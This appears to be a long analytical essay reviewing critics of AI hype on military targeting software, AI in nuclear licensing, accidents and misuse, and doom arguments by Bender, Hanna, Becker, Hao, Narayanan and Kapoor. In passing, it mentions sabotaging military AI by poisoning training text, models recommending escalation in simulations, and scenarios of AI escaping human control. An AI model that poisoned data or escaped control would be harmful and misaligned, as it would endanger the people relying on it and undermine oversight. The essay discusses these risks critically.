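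The evidence on foundation models themselves in 2024 consisted largely of sales pitches. Microsoft had suggested that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield. Primer, a defence contractor, advertised a platform that would write targeting reports from public sources, which are full of mistakes and deliberate deception. Scale AI offered US special forces an "AI ammo-factory". A critic who took such pitches as proof that the products worked would be engaging in what Vinsel calls criti-hype. Khlaaf and her co-authors instead feared that an army might buy products that did not work. They also cited simulations in which off-the-shelf models often recommended escalating a conflict, in patterns that were hard to predict.

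By April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West could cite press reports that Israeli forces were relying on foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models were known to do poorly in Arabic. A mistranslated sentence can put a name on a target list, and whoever acts on the list passes the error on. Israeli forces also used an algorithm that estimated how many civilians an attack might hit by counting the phones connected to nearby masts. It did not allow for phones that were switched off or for children who had none, though a hazard analysis would probably have identified the problem with children.

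These reports are good evidence that armies rely on fallible software, but not that worry about exotic weapons hid the problem. For that claim, Khlaaf and her co-authors cite a 2023 White House order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mostly biological sequences. Almost no existing model had reached the threshold, and an army can pick targets with far smaller programs, so the order missed the military systems already in use. But this doesn't show that talk of biological weapons caused the omission, since governments have always had their own reasons for keeping their targeting methods out of public rules. Khlaaf and her co-authors leave open whether the omission was deliberate or an oversight.

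They also consider deliberate harm. They warn that companies train commercial models on personal data, which a hostile state could extract and use to find and track people. An attacker could also sabotage a military system by planting corrupted examples in the public text used to train its underlying model. They advise governments to consider removing personal data from training sets and keeping military AI separate from commercial models.

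### What AI companies mean by safety

AI laboratories describe testing whether a model could help a terrorist or resist its makers as safety work. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They argue that these tests measure what a model could do in general, whereas safety engineers ask what might go wrong when a system does a particular job. Their main example is a Google DeepMind framework that uses a safety case to set a target. Engineers use a safety case to show that a system meets a target that has already been justified. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", because nobody can check them unless the companies put a number on "catastrophe", which they have not done.

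Better definitions would not remove the need to test for dangerous abilities, and Khlaaf and Myers West concede that safety engineering can improve such tests. Their complaint is strongest where a buyer mistakes these tests for tests of reliability. A model may refuse every request for a nerve agent and still mistranslate Arabic, but an officer who hears that it has "passed its safety evaluations" could easily assume that its translations are reliable.

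They also accuse the companies and "AI safety" organisations of using existential risk and an arms race with China to justify hurried military deployment. This is a version of the claim that AI doom and AI hype are one myth, since exaggeration by either camp makes weak systems look worth deploying. The accusation fits a company that warns of dangerous AI while selling its models to armies, but not everyone who fears extinction, since the signatories of the 2023 pause letter asked the laboratories to stop racing.

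Khlaaf and Myers West think the change of meaning has made safety easier to dismiss. They quote a 2025 speech in which the US vice president, JD Vance, said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and that winning it would take building things such as reliable power plants. Safety engineers work to make power plants reliable, so his remark shows how different the two meanings have become. Whether he would have respected safety more under its older definition is a guess.

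### Language models and reactor licences

AI companies need electricity sooner than anyone can normally build a nuclear plant, and some of them blame licensing for the delay. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide within 18 months on applications to build and operate new reactors. That July, Nuclear News' *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025) reported that two national laboratories, Oak Ridge and Idaho, had made agreements to use AI in licensing.

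Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for AI Now, examine these plans and similar ones from Microsoft and the reactor maker Westinghouse. Sofia Guerra is a fellow of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering. Companies want language models to draft licensing documents by analysing old ones, with engineers checking the result. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that the documents are a by-product of the reasoning behind them. Regulators require them so that the people responsible for a reactor have to work out and understand its dangers, and an engineer who has a model do the reasoning doesn't do this.

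In one of Microsoft's demonstrations, a user asks an OpenAI model to describe a diagram from a plant's licence renewal. Guerra and Khlaaf observe that nobody who needed this help would be qualified to work on the licence.

Guerra and Khlaaf describe how a language model's mistake could lead to a nuclear accident. The model writes a convincing passage that misstates a safety standard or a dose limit. The reviewer, who like most people tends to trust a computer's output, misses the error. This leads to a wrong conclusion about the plant's safety, which could end in a major accident. Small faults have built up into a serious accident before, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators lacked the information and training to understand fairly minor equipment failures, and they switched off their most important safety system, which led to a partial meltdown. In their history of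 nuclear regulation, Guerra and Khlaaf write that this accident taught the industry to take human error and safety culture seriously. They cite no case in which a language model caused a fault in a nuclear plant.

Some of their evidence about the models is weak. They cite an OpenAI study in which GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude answered fewer than half of the short factual questions correctly, and they contrast this with the "95–99 percent" reliability expected of nuclear systems. The models in that study date from 2024, and a score on general questions is not comparable to the chance that a shutdown system fails. The 95 to 99 percent figure is also far below the top grades in Khlaaf's own table, where the highest starts at 99.99 percent.

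A review by two NASA researchers, Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, gives Guerra and Khlaaf better support. They found no substantiated evidence that language models can properly write the arguments in a safety case, and no studies of how the automation affects the people who supervise it. They warned that giving people a different task might "set the human up to fail". Guerra and Khlaaf predict that careful checking would take longer than writing the documents unaided, and cite a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI. The prediction is plausible, but the trial used tools from early 2025, and programmers can usually run their code to test it, which isn't possible with a safety case.

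The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* asks the US government to forbid generative AI throughout the process. The case for a ban is good where a model would draft the safety argument, but weaker where an engineer would only use one to find an old document and then read the original.

Guerra and Khlaaf describe another danger that would exist even if no nuclear plant used a language model. Trump's orders called for faster reactor construction and cited a race to dominate AI. The orders also directed the regulator to reconsider the rule that every dose of radiation adds some risk, which Guerra and Khlaaf say has wide international scientific support. If a government relaxes radiation limits because it believes AI is worth the risk, exaggerated claims about AI could lead to an accident caused by the failure of ordinary pumps and valves.

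Some officials want to use AI for more than paperwork. In *Atoms for Algorithms*, an article for 404 Media, Gault (2025) covered a presentation by US Energy Department scientists on AI in power plant operations. In a passage the AI Now Institute reproduced under the same title, Khlaaf called the plans on the slides more dangerous than anything previously advertised, because they included "the elimination of human intervention". The slides described the department's hopes rather than the current operation of any plant.

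### The Pentagon's chatbots

In February 2026 Bender and Hanna discussed the US military under the Trump administration's renamed "War Department" with the journalist Naomi Klein on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In the episode, *How the War Department Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* (2026), they read aloud a 9 December press release announcing a platform called GenAI.mil. The department said it had put AI on every desktop in the Pentagon and in American bases around the world, beginning with a version of Google's Gemini. It claimed that connecting Gemini to Google search made the output reliable and promised training to "build confidence in using AI".

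Bender answered that the department should make the technology trustworthy instead of trying to get people to trust it. A safety engineer would agree, because if training raises the staff's confidence in the software but the software is no more accurate, they will check it less. Klein said that people had mostly discussed AI's errors where little was at stake, and that the army was now adopting the same error-prone technology.

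Other remarks went further than the documents. Bender spoke of "random text generators" going into crucial military systems, and hoped that the people closest to the launch systems knew better. Later she joked about possums chewing through the cords between language models and nuclear launch systems. The three read out nothing to show that such a connection exists. A chatbot on a clerk's desktop doesn't control missiles, though it could affect a decision about one if an officer used it to summarise a warning.

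Klein also called the military contracts a bailout for companies that cannot find enough willing customers. She and her hosts gave no financial evidence for this, and Bender remarked that Google was sitting on piles of money. Even if Klein is right about the motive, we cannot infer from it how often the software fails.

Klein said that AI in targeting creates a "permission structure", in which a commander can cite the machine's output as a reason to bomb a building and nobody has to answer for the deaths. She based this on Israel's conduct in Gaza, but her account of why commanders use the software is an inference. If she is right, some of these deaths resulted from misuse rather than accidents, because a commander who picks software for the long list of targets it supplies is misusing it. Such a commander would not want a more accurate program.

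Klein suspected that arms makers like war zones because they allow "an infinite margin of error" that a company testing driverless cars in San Francisco would never get. This is another guess about motive, but it again raises Starr's question of who decides how much risk is tolerable, because the people a targeting system might kill by mistake have no vote in the country that buys it.

### Why a weaker system can be more dangerous

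All these critics think the danger comes from people trusting a system to do more than it can. If two armies trust their targeting software equally, the army with the worse software will kill more of the wrong people. Exaggerating what the software can do increases the danger, because it raises trust without improving the software. By this argument, a person can fear a catastrophe because they think AI is badly overrated.

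But people's trust in a program changes with how well it works, so a lack of capability is not dangerous in itself. Nobody puts a program that fails every day in charge of a reactor. Suppose a program makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 documents and a wary reviewer catches 95 percent of them, so 10 get through. An improved version makes only 20 mistakes, but the reviewer has grown used to good work and catches just 20 percent, so 16 get through and the better program does more harm. A version that made only 5 mistakes would do less harm than either, even if the reviewer caught none. The most dangerous system may therefore be one that works well enough for people to stop checking it but still makes enough mistakes to need checking.

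### Khlaaf's answer on misuse

This argument explains accidents well, but it fits poorly with a terrorist who wants help making a virus. He can discard the model's bad answers and needs only one good one, so a more capable model makes him more dangerous. The host of a podcast interview with Khlaaf raised this risk in the introduction, published as AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, by asking what the push for military AI meant for people who might use the technology to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

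Khlaaf and Myers West argue that concern about people misusing technology is not new, since governments have long dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons and with software that criminals use. They add that misuse is not a hazard in the engineering sense, because it does not arise from a system failing at a defined job. They say that conflating misuse with hazards weakens the methods engineers use to find faults.

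The distinction is useful to an engineer who has to certify a reactor, but much less useful to an official deciding whether a company may release a model. The official needs to know how likely the model is to help a poisoner, whatever that danger is called. An existing danger can also grow. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves write that safety and security are closely related, and they discuss at length how enemies might sabotage military AI.

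In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and her co-authors criticise the proposed remedies more than they examine the danger. They argue that computing thresholds fail because smaller models can match larger ones, and that keeping a model's internal parameters secret fails because outsiders can reconstruct much of a model from its answers. If both points are right, and models can give real help with a biological weapon, that help will be harder to contain. Judging whether the help is real requires trials with novices, which *Mind the Gap* does not analyse.

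By November 2025 Khlaaf had accepted one route to misuse of this kind. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that companies may train models on confidential nuclear data, and that a state or group that doesn't know how to build a nuclear weapon might then learn from the model. This danger depends on the model being trained on secrets, so one can accept it and still doubt that an ordinary chatbot would help. It is still a forecast. Guerra and Khlaaf name no group that has extracted nuclear secrets this way, and no reactor that a chatbot has damaged. They take both dangers seriously because they can describe how each would happen and because the harm would be enormous. People who warn about biological weapons reason in the same way, so calling their concern hypothetical is not enough to dismiss it.

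## 2025: what three books on AI hype say about weapons and system failures

Three books published in April and May 2025 brought the dispute over doom and hype to general readers. *The AI Con*, by the academics Bender and Hanna, is a polemic. *More Everything Forever*, by the science journalist Adam Becker, attacks Silicon Valley's plans for the future, and *Empire of AI*, by the reporter Karen Hao, is a history of OpenAI. All four authors link doomers to boosters and think AI is already doing serious harm, but they concentrate on different dangers.

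### How Bender and Hanna define doom

The sixth chapter of *The AI Con*, which Bender and Hanna wrote in 2024, covers doomers and boosters. It takes its title from a line by HAL, the computer that defies its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blogger Matthew Adelstein quotes the chapter at length in a scathing review, *"The AI Con" Con*. According to him, it begins by describing doom as a scenario in which machines become "sentient" enough to have their own preferences and interests, which differ markedly from humanity's.

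In their book's opening chapter, Bender and Hanna call doom a popular trope in which "machines with minds of their own" may kill us all, intentionally or not. In *Beyond the Hype*, their summary of the book, they write that doomerism is "predicated on" the development of AGI, which they describe as a system that can do a variety of tasks at least as well as people.

These definitions describe different machines. Sentience is the capacity to feel, whereas AGI is a level of performance, and a program could do everything a tax lawyer does without feeling anything. Adelstein objects that doomers have said many times that a dangerous AI need not be conscious. Companies are training AI to carry out long plans, and a system pursuing a goal could kill people along the way without experiencing anything. Adelstein is right about what doomers usually argue. But Bender and Hanna put "sentient" in quotation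 marks, so they may have meant it loosely, and their AGI description is closer to what most doomers fear.

None of these definitions covers a person who uses a chatbot to help make a virus. That person supplies the intention, so the machine needs no mind and only has to be good at one task. Bender and Hanna may still think that other things could go terribly wrong, but a reader who took their narrow definition of doom as a definition of AI catastrophe would miss this kind of case.

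### Alignment, evidence and the climate

In a passage that Adelstein quotes, Bender and Hanna reject alignment, the effort to prevent misalignment, because they think it assumes that AI development is inevitable. They give four reasons for disagreeing with that assumption:

- what companies now build as AI does not work for, or help, most people on earth;
- nobody has a clear, precise definition of AI;
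- no solid evidence shows that 70 years of research are leading to that undefined destination;
- the development of mass automation tools is not socially desirable.

Adelstein replies that a government can plan for biological weapons without believing that someone will inevitably build them. This is a good answer to the charge that alignment assumes inevitability. It does not address the last reason, because a person who thinks a technology is undesirable may prefer to stop it rather than make it safer. Some doomers agree, including those who signed the 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause.

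The other three reasons give little reassurance about misuse. A tool that is useless to most people can still help a poisoner, whether or not AI is well defined or research is on a path to AGI. Stopping mass automation, as Bender and Hanna want, would help because a model that is never built can't give dangerous advice, but it would do less about models that people have already downloaded.

Adelstein says that in this chapter Bender and Hanna also regard the doomers' claim as extraordinary and ask for extraordinary evidence. He wonders what is so extraordinary about it, given that companies are trying to build very intelligent machines and have enormous incentives to succeed.

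They disagree about how likely the claim is to start with, but an official deciding on a precaution must also consider the consequences of being wrong. If a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a $10 billion disaster, it is worth buying when the chance of that disaster is above 1 in 1,000, even though such odds don't prove the disaster is coming. Safety engineers go further and put the burden of proof on the builder. Bender and Hanna's demand puts it on the person giving the warning, which is reasonable when that person predicts the end of humanity. But the claim that a chatbot helps novices with laboratory work is ordinary, and a trial can test it.

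Bender and Hanna write that AI will not kill us all "but climate change might". They expect the world to miss the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2 degrees Celsius, and say that AI is making matters worse. Data centres produce carbon, making their chips releases long-lasting chemicals, and backup generators are projected to cause more respiratory illness in some of the poorest parts of the United States.

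Adelstein answers that a person who sends 100 prompts uses about 0.1 percent of their daily power. That doesn't settle how much power billions of users and the companies serving them consume. More important for the argument about doom, Bender and Hanna accept a forecast of worldwide disaster when they trust the science behind it. Forecasters of superintelligence have nothing comparable to climate scientists' decades of measurements. This is a fair reason to believe the climate forecast over theirs, but climate change doesn't make a laboratory virus any less likely.

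Both mentions of biological weapons in Adelstein's review are his own. He uses one to illustrate planning and the other to answer Bender and Hanna's complaint that people ignore suffering in poor countries for the sake of "hypothetical threats of rogue algorithms". If AI enabled someone to build a biological weapon capable of ending humanity, he writes, that would be bad for people in poor countries too. He gives no evidence that AI would enable this. Since he chose passages that he wanted to attack, readers can't tell from his review what else the chapter contains.

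### What Bender and Hanna had already answered

Three weeks before their book went on sale in the United States, Bender and Hanna (2025) recorded a podcast episode that bears on several of Adelstein's objections. In *AGI*, they discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and overtake people at every task within about two years. Humanity dies in one of the scenario's two endings.

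The scenario's writers say in a footnote that they don't care whether an AI truly understands anything, and that readers may substitute "behaves as if it understands". Adelstein makes much the same argument about consciousness. Bender replied that the two are not equivalent. She said someone who takes the output at face value is in a very different position from someone who knows it is only synthetic text.

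Her answer works well for accidents caused by misplaced trust but badly for hacking, because code can break into a bank's computer whether or not the program that wrote it understood anything.

Early in the episode, Hanna read out the abilities that the scenario's website tracks, including hacking, politics and "bio weapons", and went straight on to its charts. Bender was more specific about coding. She thought the forecasters treated text generators as though they were only steps away from real programming, ignoring what a computer science degree teaches about testing and algorithm design. If she had been right, people would also have had less reason to worry about AI-assisted hacking. But by the end of 2025, AI systems could already find and exploit flaws in real software. Bender and Hanna returned to AI agents in 2026.

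Adelstein also complains that Bender and Hanna never discuss the other side's arguments. They said in the episode that this was deliberate. Hanna didn't want to debate people whose every assumption she found absurd, and Bender said they would ridicule such people instead. Their summary also recommends "ridicule as praxis" to readers. Ridicule may help people who feel pressed to use a chatbot at work, but they can't use it to judge whether a particular forecast about hacking is correct.

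Hanna later cited *AI 2027* as evidence that doomers and boosters are often the same people, telling KQED that the scenario's lead author works at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo had already left the company by then. The scenario's website describes him as a former OpenAI researcher, and Bender had read that description aloud on the podcast. Because he left OpenAI and now warns about its plans, he is a poor example of a doomer who works in the industry, though others do fit that description.

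### The accidents in *The AI Con*

Bender and Hanna say far more about systems already in use. They prefer the word "automation" and ask what a company is automating, because it might be anything from a film recommendation to a decision about bail, a loan or a welfare payment. They accept that some machine learning is worth using, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan to examine closely, both of which have a defined job and suitable training data.

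*On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from the first chapter of Bender and Hanna's book, describes what happens when companies overpromise. In 2017 a Palestinian man posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with the Arabic for "good morning". Facebook's software translated this into Hebrew as "attack them", and the Israeli authorities arrested him without consulting an Arabic speaker. A Tesla employee died when his car ran off the road in what the company called "Full Self-Driving" mode. On Thanksgiving Day 2022, hours after Elon Musk announced that the feature was available, a Tesla using it was in an eight-car pileup on the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland. In Britain in 2020, an algorithm calculated A-level grades for thousands of students, partly from the results of earlier pupils at their schools. Protests forced the government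 to withdraw the grades.

Bender and Hanna find the same sequence in all their stories of this kind. Somebody "oversold an automated system", people relied on it to do what they had been told it could do, and then they or others got hurt. This is a useful theory of accidents because it explains why the police in the bulldozer case did not check the translation.

Bender and Hanna's opening pages include harms that don't follow this sequence. They describe apps that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, which high school students use to harass classmates. Nobody has oversold these apps, which work as intended for users who want to hurt someone. Bender and Hanna object that the apps let students do this "with a few clicks". That is a complaint about uplift, since a skilled person with enough time could already have faked a picture. People who worry about biological weapons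 also fear that software will give many people an ability that once took training. The evidence differs, because the fake pictures are already circulating in schools, while the chatbot-assisted virus is a forecast.

Bender and Hanna also discuss weapons in their opening pages. They write that Gospel, one of the Israeli targeting systems that Khlaaf and her co-authors discuss, greatly widened the range of possible targets in Gaza to include high-rise residential blocks where a single member of Hamas might live. A former officer described the result as a "mass assassination factory". In their account, the campaign killed tens of thousands of civilians in its first three months, which is catastrophic by any reasonable standard. They add that the AI system was far from the only factor. It made choosing targets faster and easier to justify, but this doesn't show how many people would have lived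 if analysts had worked without it.

Bender and Hanna also trace the historical connection between AI and the military. They write that the founders of AI research sought money from a US defence establishment that was trying to outdo the Soviet Union. Marvin Minsky, one of those founders, argued in 1956 that people are a kind of complicated machine, which implied that circuits might replace them in military and industrial work. Bender and Hanna use this history to explain where the exaggeration came from. It also supports a worry about accidents, since an army that accepts Minsky's view will be more willing to remove people from decision-making.

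The book's fourth chapter, on health care and social services, is 34 pages long, somewhat longer than the chapter on doomers and boosters. In their summary, Bender and Hanna report that Greg Corrado, head of health AI at Google, said he would not want the company's Med-PaLM system to be part of his own family's care, though he had boasted that it passed a medical licensing exam. They dispute that it passed, and argue that multiple-choice questions are a bad way to develop a medical tool anyway. They expect governments to use such systems to justify cutting services, leaving chatbots for everyone except the powerful, who would keep human doctors and lawyers.

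None of the accidents in these stories is a catastrophe. One driver died, and the students got new grades. Bender and Hanna write that where a case of AI hype does not fit their sequence, the harm is usually "either diffuse or undocumented". Diffuse harm can still add up. Suppose hospitals used one program to decide which emergency patients could wait, and it caused one more death per 10,000 visits than nurses would have. Over 50 million visits a year, that would be 5,000 extra deaths. A hospital with 25,000 visits would have two or three of them and might never suspect the program. If an update then introduced a new fault everywhere on the same day, thousands could die within weeks. This example is invented, but all it requires is a widely used program and a fault that nobody catches in time.

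The notes for a 2026 podcast with Bender and Hanna describe the book's subject as a looming "social, cultural, and knowledge catastrophe". "Catastrophe" fits if hospitals, courts and schools stop working for most people. Hanna told KQED that chatbot text spreads through the world's information like a toxic spill that nobody can really clean up. A decline like that would be hard to date or measure, and Bender and Hanna's individual cases illustrate the danger but don't establish how far it has gone.

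### Becker's case against superintelligence

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, discussed his book *More Everything Forever* on the podcast Keen On America. According to the show notes, he accuses Silicon Valley's leaders of promoting both exaggerated dangers and exaggerated promises. He thinks both rest on the mistaken belief that a superintelligent machine is coming. In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, an interview by Hendrix (2025), he compared this belief to religious faith and said it persuades rich men that their interests are the same as humanity's.

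Becker's main objection is that intelligence is not one measurable quantity that an engineer could keep increasing. He told Hendrix that he doesn't think general intelligence "is a thing", and that AGI is a badly defined machine that nobody knows how to build. If he is right, an AI seems much less likely to become better at everything at once, because a system that is brilliant at chemistry might remain hopeless at politics. But a poisoner would need only the chemistry, and the drug-design program that proposed chemical weapons in 2022 had no general intelligence.

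Becker also attacks the expectation of endless growth. If energy use grows by 3 percent a year, it doubles about every 23 years and increases roughly 370-fold in two centuries. He reckons that people would be using all the energy on Earth by around then, and all the Sun's output a thousand years later. This is a strong argument against plans for perpetual expansion, but it has little bearing on the next decade, since a company could build a dangerous machine long before growth reached these limits.

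Becker next assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence could be built. Sam Altman has suggested building one and asking it how to deal with climate change, which Becker compares to asking for three wishes. Becker replies that people already have most of the technology they need and that the main obstacle is political persuasion. In his view, a superintelligence could overcome that obstacle only by taking over the world, which nobody should want.

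In the book, Becker makes the same argument about "the lurking potential for nuclear war", calling it a social problem that needs a social solution. Keeping missiles ready to launch or letting software interpret a warning is certainly a political decision. But the alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983 came from a technical malfunction, and a better sensor might have prevented it. Becker's argument is a good answer to someone who expects AI to abolish war, but it doesn't address how reliable a government's warning system must be.

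Becker dismisses superintelligence but still expects a catastrophe. He told Hendrix that the technology billionaires will fail to build their god and will "destroy the world along the way". He argues that they will burn more coal and gas to power data centres, on the promise that a future machine will repair the climate, and that this machine will never arrive. He speaks of millions or billions of deaths from climate change. An AI failure could contribute to these deaths without anyone misusing a chatbot, because the harm would come from governments planning around a product that does not exist.

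### Becker on misuse and engineered pandemics

According to the notes for Keen On America, Becker wants people to worry less about future superintelligence and more about how people use existing AI systems, the resources those systems consume and "their potential for misuse".

The examples in Becker's conversation with Hendrix involve governments. Hendrix mentioned a Reuters report that Elon Musk's team in Washington had allegedly used AI to search federal employees' emails for signs of hostility to Donald Trump. Curtis Yarvin, a writer who wants to replace democracy with autocratic rule, has proposed replacing civil servants with loyalists, and Becker agreed that the alleged search closely resembled that proposal. If the report is true, the search was a clear case of misuse.

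Becker said that Trump's advisers had asked ChatGPT what tariffs to charge. He called the evidence for this fairly compelling but did not describe it. He feared more that men who believe AI can do anything will dismantle the government and hand most of its functions to software. He did not explain how any particular service would fail. But if the state could no longer pay pensions or inspect food because the software was worse than its owners believed, that would be a catastrophic failure of vital services.

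Becker engages more directly with warnings about human extinction in the book's fourth chapter, which Manuel Del Río Rodríguez, a critical reader, summarises in *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA*. Becker interviewed Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6. Ord's estimates by cause, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), include 1 in 10 for AI that escapes human control, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for climate change.

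These are rough personal judgements, but they imply a risk of catastrophe even if superintelligence is a fantasy. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding every catastrophe is 5/6 and the chance of avoiding one caused by AI is 9/10, so the chance of avoiding all the others is 5/6 divided by 9/10, or 25/27. That leaves a 2 in 27 chance of catastrophe, about 1 in 14, with no risk from AI. A reader who fully accepts Becker's case against superintelligence still has to assess the figure for pandemics.

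According to Del Río Rodríguez, Becker disagrees with Ord mainly about climate change. Becker writes that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill are "out of step with the scientific mainstream" on what extreme warming could do to civilisation, partly because they fail to imagine how it might combine with other dangers. Del Río Rodríguez checked two of the notes behind this claim. One led to a philosopher's review of MacAskill's book and the other to an article by Émile Torres, and neither is a survey of climate scientists. Becker may still be right about the risk, but these sources are weak evidence for what most scientists believe.

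Becker also argues in the chapter that tiny changes in a guessed probability can completely change what longtermists recommend. He draws on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who criticises surveys of AI risk for polling unrepresentative groups about an undefined technology. His argument about guessed probabilities counts against relying on Ord's pandemic estimate of 1 in 30 as much as on his AI estimate of 1 in 10. But it gives no reason to think that the true figure is low, and biologists have some evidence to work with, because laboratories have altered viruses and natural pandemics have happened. Del Río Rodríguez's summary does not include Becker's view of the pandemic estimate itself.

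Becker borrows another argument from the philosopher David Thorstad. To have even a 37 percent chance of surviving a billion years, humanity would need an average extinction risk of about one in a billion per year. Thorstad doubts that anyone could know the risk will fall that low. If he is right, longtermists have overestimated how much future there is to save. But the chance of a pandemic in the next ten years doesn't depend on this argument, and someone who cares only about people alive today still has good reason to prevent one.

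Becker also complains that once someone has labelled a threat existential, no lesser threat can outweigh it. This would be a serious fault in longtermism, since most disasters involving weapons or infrastructure would leave survivors. A commenter on Del Río Rodríguez's post shows that longtermism doesn't require this view. If extinction would destroy humanity's whole chance of a good long-term future, and a terrible plague would reduce that chance by a tenth, then the plague counts a tenth as much, and a plague ten times as likely as extinction deserves equal attention. A longtermist who reasons this way should care about dangers well short of extinction.

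### Hao's doomers and boomers

Karen Hao has covered OpenAI since before ChatGPT, and her praise appears on the British jacket of *The AI Con*. She calls the optimists "boomers" rather than boosters. In her account, boomers expect AGI to bring a utopia and doomers expect it to destroy humanity, but both groups conclude that people like themselves should control it. She uses this split to help explain the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and reinstated him within days.

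This is mainly a charge about power, so it can apply even to a warning that is true. A company that restricts access to a model because it could help someone build a biological weapon makes the public safer, but also keeps a valuable technology to itself. Whatever Hao's readers think of AGI, they have reason to ask who checked the company's finding and who gets access. Her labels alone don't show how *Empire of AI* treats OpenAI's tests of whether its models could help people make weapons.

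She reports at length on people whom the industry has already harmed. They include Kenyan workers who read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter, and communities in Chile that fought planned data centres because they feared for their water. She compares the companies to colonial empires that take labour and resources from people with little power to refuse. Safety work can itself hurt people, as it did when the Kenyan workers had to read the material that the model was meant to avoid.

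### Coverage of each danger

The table lists only dangers the authors are known to discuss, so the books may also discuss others.

| Book | Risk | Depth of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Con* | Targeting software in Gaza | A brief case in the first chapter |
| *The AI Con* | Failures in driving, translation and policing | Several brief cases in the first chapter |
| *The AI Con* | Automated health care and social services | A full chapter |
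| *The AI Con* | Sexual deepfakes | A brief case in the first chapter |
| *More Everything Forever* | Climate change | Argued at length against Ord and MacAskill |
| *More Everything Forever* | Nuclear war | Described as a political problem |
| *More Everything Forever* | Misuse of existing AI systems | Raised in interviews about the book, with governments as the examples |
| *Empire of AI* | Harm to data workers and local water supplies | Reported at length |

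## 2025 to 2026: AI as Normal Technology on accidents and misuse

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same spring as the three books. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Kapoor was a doctoral candidate there. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they go through, one by one, the ways it might cause a catastrophe.

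Narayanan and Kapoor argue that utopians and dystopians both treat AI as a separate species because both imagine a single scale of intelligence on which machines will overtake people. They respond that nobody can measure different species on one scale, and that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another tool, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and a person using one.

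This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that doom and hype are one myth unusual. Bender and Hanna think both doomers and boosters overrate what the machines can do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think it's a mistake to assume that people can't stop a more capable system from gaining dangerous power. In their view, a catastrophe could still happen if people gave a system too much power or used it to hurt others. They write that they worry more about people using AI for their own ends, including terrorism and cyberwarfare, than about AI pursuing its own goals. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly doubts that AI has motives but says software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

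*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that comparing AI with people who use AI makes the claim true by construction, since every improvement in the machine also counts as an improvement in the person. It gives the example of chess, where human partners stopped adding anything to the best programs around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess example but think few real tasks reward speed so heavily. This dispute matters little for misuse, because by Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning, a poisoner with a good AI system is more powerful than one without it.

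"AI as Normal Technology" describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, and they decline to put probabilities on the alternatives. Catastrophes are seldom the median outcome. The median year has no pandemic, for example, but governments still need to prepare for one. A reader can therefore accept their forecast of slow economic change and still be undecided about their view of risk. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, written for their newsletter of the same name, they likewise wrote that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so it is coherent to accept only one.

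### Accidents

Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents to stay manageable partly because organisations are slow to use complicated AI where mistakes are serious. One of their examples is a program from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the test data included part of the answer.

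The example supports the paper's claim that complicated models hide faults that testers miss. It is weaker evidence that caution keeps such models out of settings where errors are dangerous, because hospitals were already using this one. Slow adoption limits how many institutions can fail at once, but it doesn't protect patients at the first hospitals to adopt a faulty model. "AI as Normal Technology" also mentions a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

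"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the companies that build and deploy AI should be responsible for preventing accidents, and it borrows methods from older kinds of engineering. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. A circuit breaker halts a system when some measurement passes a limit, like those stock exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash. "Least privilege" gives a program access only to what its task requires. The paper argues against having a person approve every action, because either that person soon starts approving actions without checking them, or the company loses business to a competitor that skips the step.

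Khlaaf's safety engineers would recognise these methods, but those engineers demand proof that a system is reliable before anyone switches it on. Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on the profit motive, since they expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be profitable. The profit motive works when customers can see the mistakes, but a hospital may not notice a few extra deaths a year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety regulation to cover such cases, but a regulator would first have to discover the deaths.

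*AI as Normal Technology* also describes an accident that the market could not correct in time. If one company's AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, a fault in it could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and the company's later bankruptcy would do little to make up for the loss. The paper treats the concentration of so much power in one company as a bigger problem than the fault.

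### Arms races

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the race to deploy AI with earlier races in steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Companies in those industries could skimp on safety because other people bore the cost of accidents. The races ended when regulation made the companies pay for them.

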